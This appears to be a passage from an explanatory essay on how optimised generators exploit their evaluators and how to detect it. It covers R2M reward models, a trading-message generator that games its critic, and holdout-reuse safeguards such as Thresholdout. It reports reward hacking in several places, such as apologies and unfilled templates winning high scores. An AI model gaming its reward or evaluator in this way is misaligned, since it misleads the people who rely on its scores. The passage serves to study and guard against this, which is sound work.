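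R2M gives the reward model the generator's hidden states, the numbers that the generator's last layer computes for each response. A small attention module extracts information from these states and blends it with the reward model's summary of the text. This summary has all the weight at first and always keeps at least 60%. After each update to the generator, training adjusts only the attention module and the final scoring layer.

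An evaluator with access to the generator's hidden states could in principle learn to tell exploitative responses from normal ones. Huang and colleagues sorted responses into these two groups by hand and compared their hidden states. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 across the two groups.

However, the training signal does not directly teach that distinction. R2M uses no new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring response as better and the lowest-scoring response as worse. If an apology gets the highest score, the update strengthens the preference for apologies. Huang and colleagues use the apology case to illustrate the problem, not to test their method.

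The results were still good. The table gives win rates corrected for answer length for a chat model based on Llama 3 8B, and win rates for a smaller model that summarised Reddit posts. All the trained versions used the same policy-gradient method.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
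| R2M without retraining | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Retraining the scoring layer on its own rankings improved chat results but worsened summaries, so frequent updating does not guarantee improvement. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered R2M's chat result to 25.4%, which is good evidence that the states carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment. It is uncertain whether R2M can correct the reward model's confident errors, such as the one it made with apologies.

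### A critic that learns during training

Stock exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. Traders change it by sending messages that place, cancel or execute orders. A model that generates realistic messages can act as a simulated market for testing trading strategies, but small errors build up as the model continues from its own output.

In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) tried to make such a generator more realistic. They started with a 78.5-million-parameter model trained on messages about Alphabet's shares. The evaluator was a critic, a network that learns to distinguish real message streams from generated ones, and the critic's score was the generator's reward. The critic kept learning from the generator's newest output throughout training.

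At each step, the researchers tried 16 small random changes to the generator's parameters. They ran every changed version from the same 128 market situations, passed its messages through a simulated exchange, and moved the parameters towards the changes that scored best. As safeguards of the kinds already described, they used an ensemble of five networks as the critic, took the mean of the networks' scores minus their standard deviation, and added a KL penalty to keep the generator near its starting point.

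To measure realism independently, the researchers compared real and generated streams on 21 statistics, such as trading volume, the time between messages, and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). They averaged the 21 differences into one error figure.

In each of three 50-step pilot runs, the error fell steadily until about steps 15 to 20, reaching 16.4% to 21.7% below that of the starting model. Then the generator began to exploit the critic, and realism declined. By step 50, the error was roughly back to the starting level in two runs and 25.4% above it in the third.

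Over the same period, the critic's chance of ranking a real stream above a generated one started at about 62%. It fell to 51%, almost pure guessing, at steps 20 to 25, and later recovered to 64%. The critic was therefore getting better at spotting generated streams while the generator it was training got worse. One possible reason is that the generator's reward depends on how the critic ranks generated streams against each other, and a critic can get that ranking wrong even when it can separate real streams from generated ones.

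Stronger optimisation did not help. When each step used 32 or 64 random changes and the total number of simulations stayed the same, the best checkpoint (a saved version of the generator) typically came at step 15 instead of step 20. A run with four times as many simulations per step did no better in the final test.

The market experiment by Bismuth and colleagues shows that exploitation can still occur when the evaluator learns at every step. It cannot show how long the updates delayed exploitation, because the researchers did not also train against a frozen critic. The evidence for a delay comes from iterated RLHF.

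### Choosing a checkpoint with an outside measure

For their main experiment, the researchers trained ten generators for 30 steps and saved a checkpoint every two steps. They chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on the 21 statistics, using data from the training period. They ignored the critic's score so that exploiting the critic's errors could not get a checkpoint chosen. The chosen checkpoints came from steps 10 to 20.

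They then scored each chosen checkpoint once on 28 trading days from January and February 2026, which they had kept out of training and selection. They gave two controls the same final test.

| Generator | Change in error from the starting model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the critic | −17.6% | −19.7% to −15.3% |
| Best of eight random changes | +5.3% | +2.5% to +8.1% |
| More of the original training | +0.5% | −2.3% to +3.4% |

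The random changes were as large as those that training had made to the chosen checkpoints, and the researchers selected among them in the same way. Some random changes to a large model improve it, so a careful search might find a better generator without the critic, and the sealed data alone cannot rule this out. The best of the eight random changes made the generator worse, which suggests that the improvement came from the critic's score. Eight is a small sample, though, and a larger search might have found a change that helped.

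The sealed data also showed how much selection had inflated the results. In three runs, error fell by an average of 19.4% on the data used for selection and 17.5% on the sealed data.

A further experiment changed the critic's input. One version scored streams using the internal representation of a frozen copy of the generator's network. This critic was easier to exploit. Its reward rose with the error, at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8, and two of three runs decayed back to the starting level. Even so, the checkpoints chosen by the outside measure had the best average result of any version, with an error 21.4% lower than the starting model's. Their results also varied most, with reductions from 11.5% to 28.2%, compared with 15.7% to 19.7% for a critic that read the raw messages.

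That result is a reason for caution about R2M, which also builds the evaluator partly on the generator's representation. The weakness may not carry over, because R2M uses the current generator's states and keeps a separate reward model.

The outside measure also has limits. The researchers used the same 21 statistics to select checkpoints and to test them, so the sealed data could not expose a flaw in the statistics. An average can also hide a failure, and here the error in the spread grew by 34%, probably because the critic received the messages but not the order book they produced. Two other tests were more reassuring. Over 500 generated messages, the trained generator's divergence from real data grew 2.3-fold, compared with 3.1-fold before training, and it predicted the direction of prices about as well as it had at the start.

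### Applying the same checks elsewhere

Any project that optimises a score can use similar checks. One is a second evaluator trained on other data, as in the molecule-design experiments. A fall in its score while the proxy score rises is a stronger warning than a slower rise, which may only mean that the two evaluators differed from the start.

A sealed test should use data that had no influence on training or selection, and preferably a different measure too. For a chatbot, that could mean new prompts and human ratings. For a trading strategy, it means data from a later period and realistic trading costs.

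Reading outputs by hand takes little time and has uncovered some of the strangest exploits, such as research proposals that were unfilled templates. It works best on the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose a trick appears in 1% of all outputs but in 30% of those with top scores. Ten random outputs have about a 10% chance of including it, while ten from the top have a 97% chance.

To control for luck in selection, a developer can put worthless candidates through the same selection procedure. In a search for trading strategies, the developer could test an equal number of strategies with random signals on the same prices. If the best of these scores nearly as well as the best real candidate, the search has produced little evidence of skill.

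### How a test becomes a training signal

All these checks become less reliable when developers keep acting on the results. If a team checks the generator against a holdout, changes the generator in response, and then checks it again, the team is optimising the holdout score by hand.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how quickly reusing a holdout set can make its results misleading. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, in size. The analyst then built a classifier in which up to 500 of these attributes voted on each label. Its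 accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the filter by luck, and their average correlation with the label in the holdout is about 0.015. Adding 500 votes gives a total signal of $500\times0.015$, or about 7.6 using the unrounded correlation, against random variation with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500}$, or 22.4. A signal of 0.34 standard deviations makes the vote right 63% of the time. Each attribute's correlation is weak, but because the filter used the holdout to select them, these chance correlations add up in the vote.

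The damage depends on how much information the answers reveal. Suppose a holdout has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being badly misleading about any generator chosen in advance. Dwork and colleagues prove that if there were $N$ possible sets of earlier answers, the chance for a generator chosen after seeing them is at most $N$ times as large. One hundred unrestricted yes-or-no answers have $2^{100}$ possible combinations, so the bound is useless. If the developer asks only whether the generator still passes, and stops at the first failure, there are at most 101 possible sets of answers and the chance is at most about 1%. A holdout can therefore support many checks for early stopping if the developer learns nothing else from it.

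Their main procedure, Thresholdout, extends this idea to numerical scores. The analyst can see the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program calculates its average on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise, the program returns the training average.
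4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

An analyst who is not overfitting learns only that the two averages are close. The noise hides the holdout's finer details, which a search would otherwise fit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the attributes were weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

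Queries that expose overfitting greatly increase the number of holdout examples needed, while queries that confirm the training result barely affect it. To answer 1,000 queries to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout examples for each unit of budget. Raising the number of queries to a million increases that requirement by only about 60%, but doubling the budget doubles the total, at least until the budget is in the tens of thousands. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use. In their experiment, much less noise and 10,000 holdout examples were enough.

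The guarantee assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. Market data violate this assumption because neighbouring days are related and markets change, so a holdout used only once remains safer for trading strategies.

Thresholdout also protects only against chance patterns. If a judge favours padded answers, it inflates the training and holdout scores equally, so the difference between them stays below the threshold and the program returns the inflated score.
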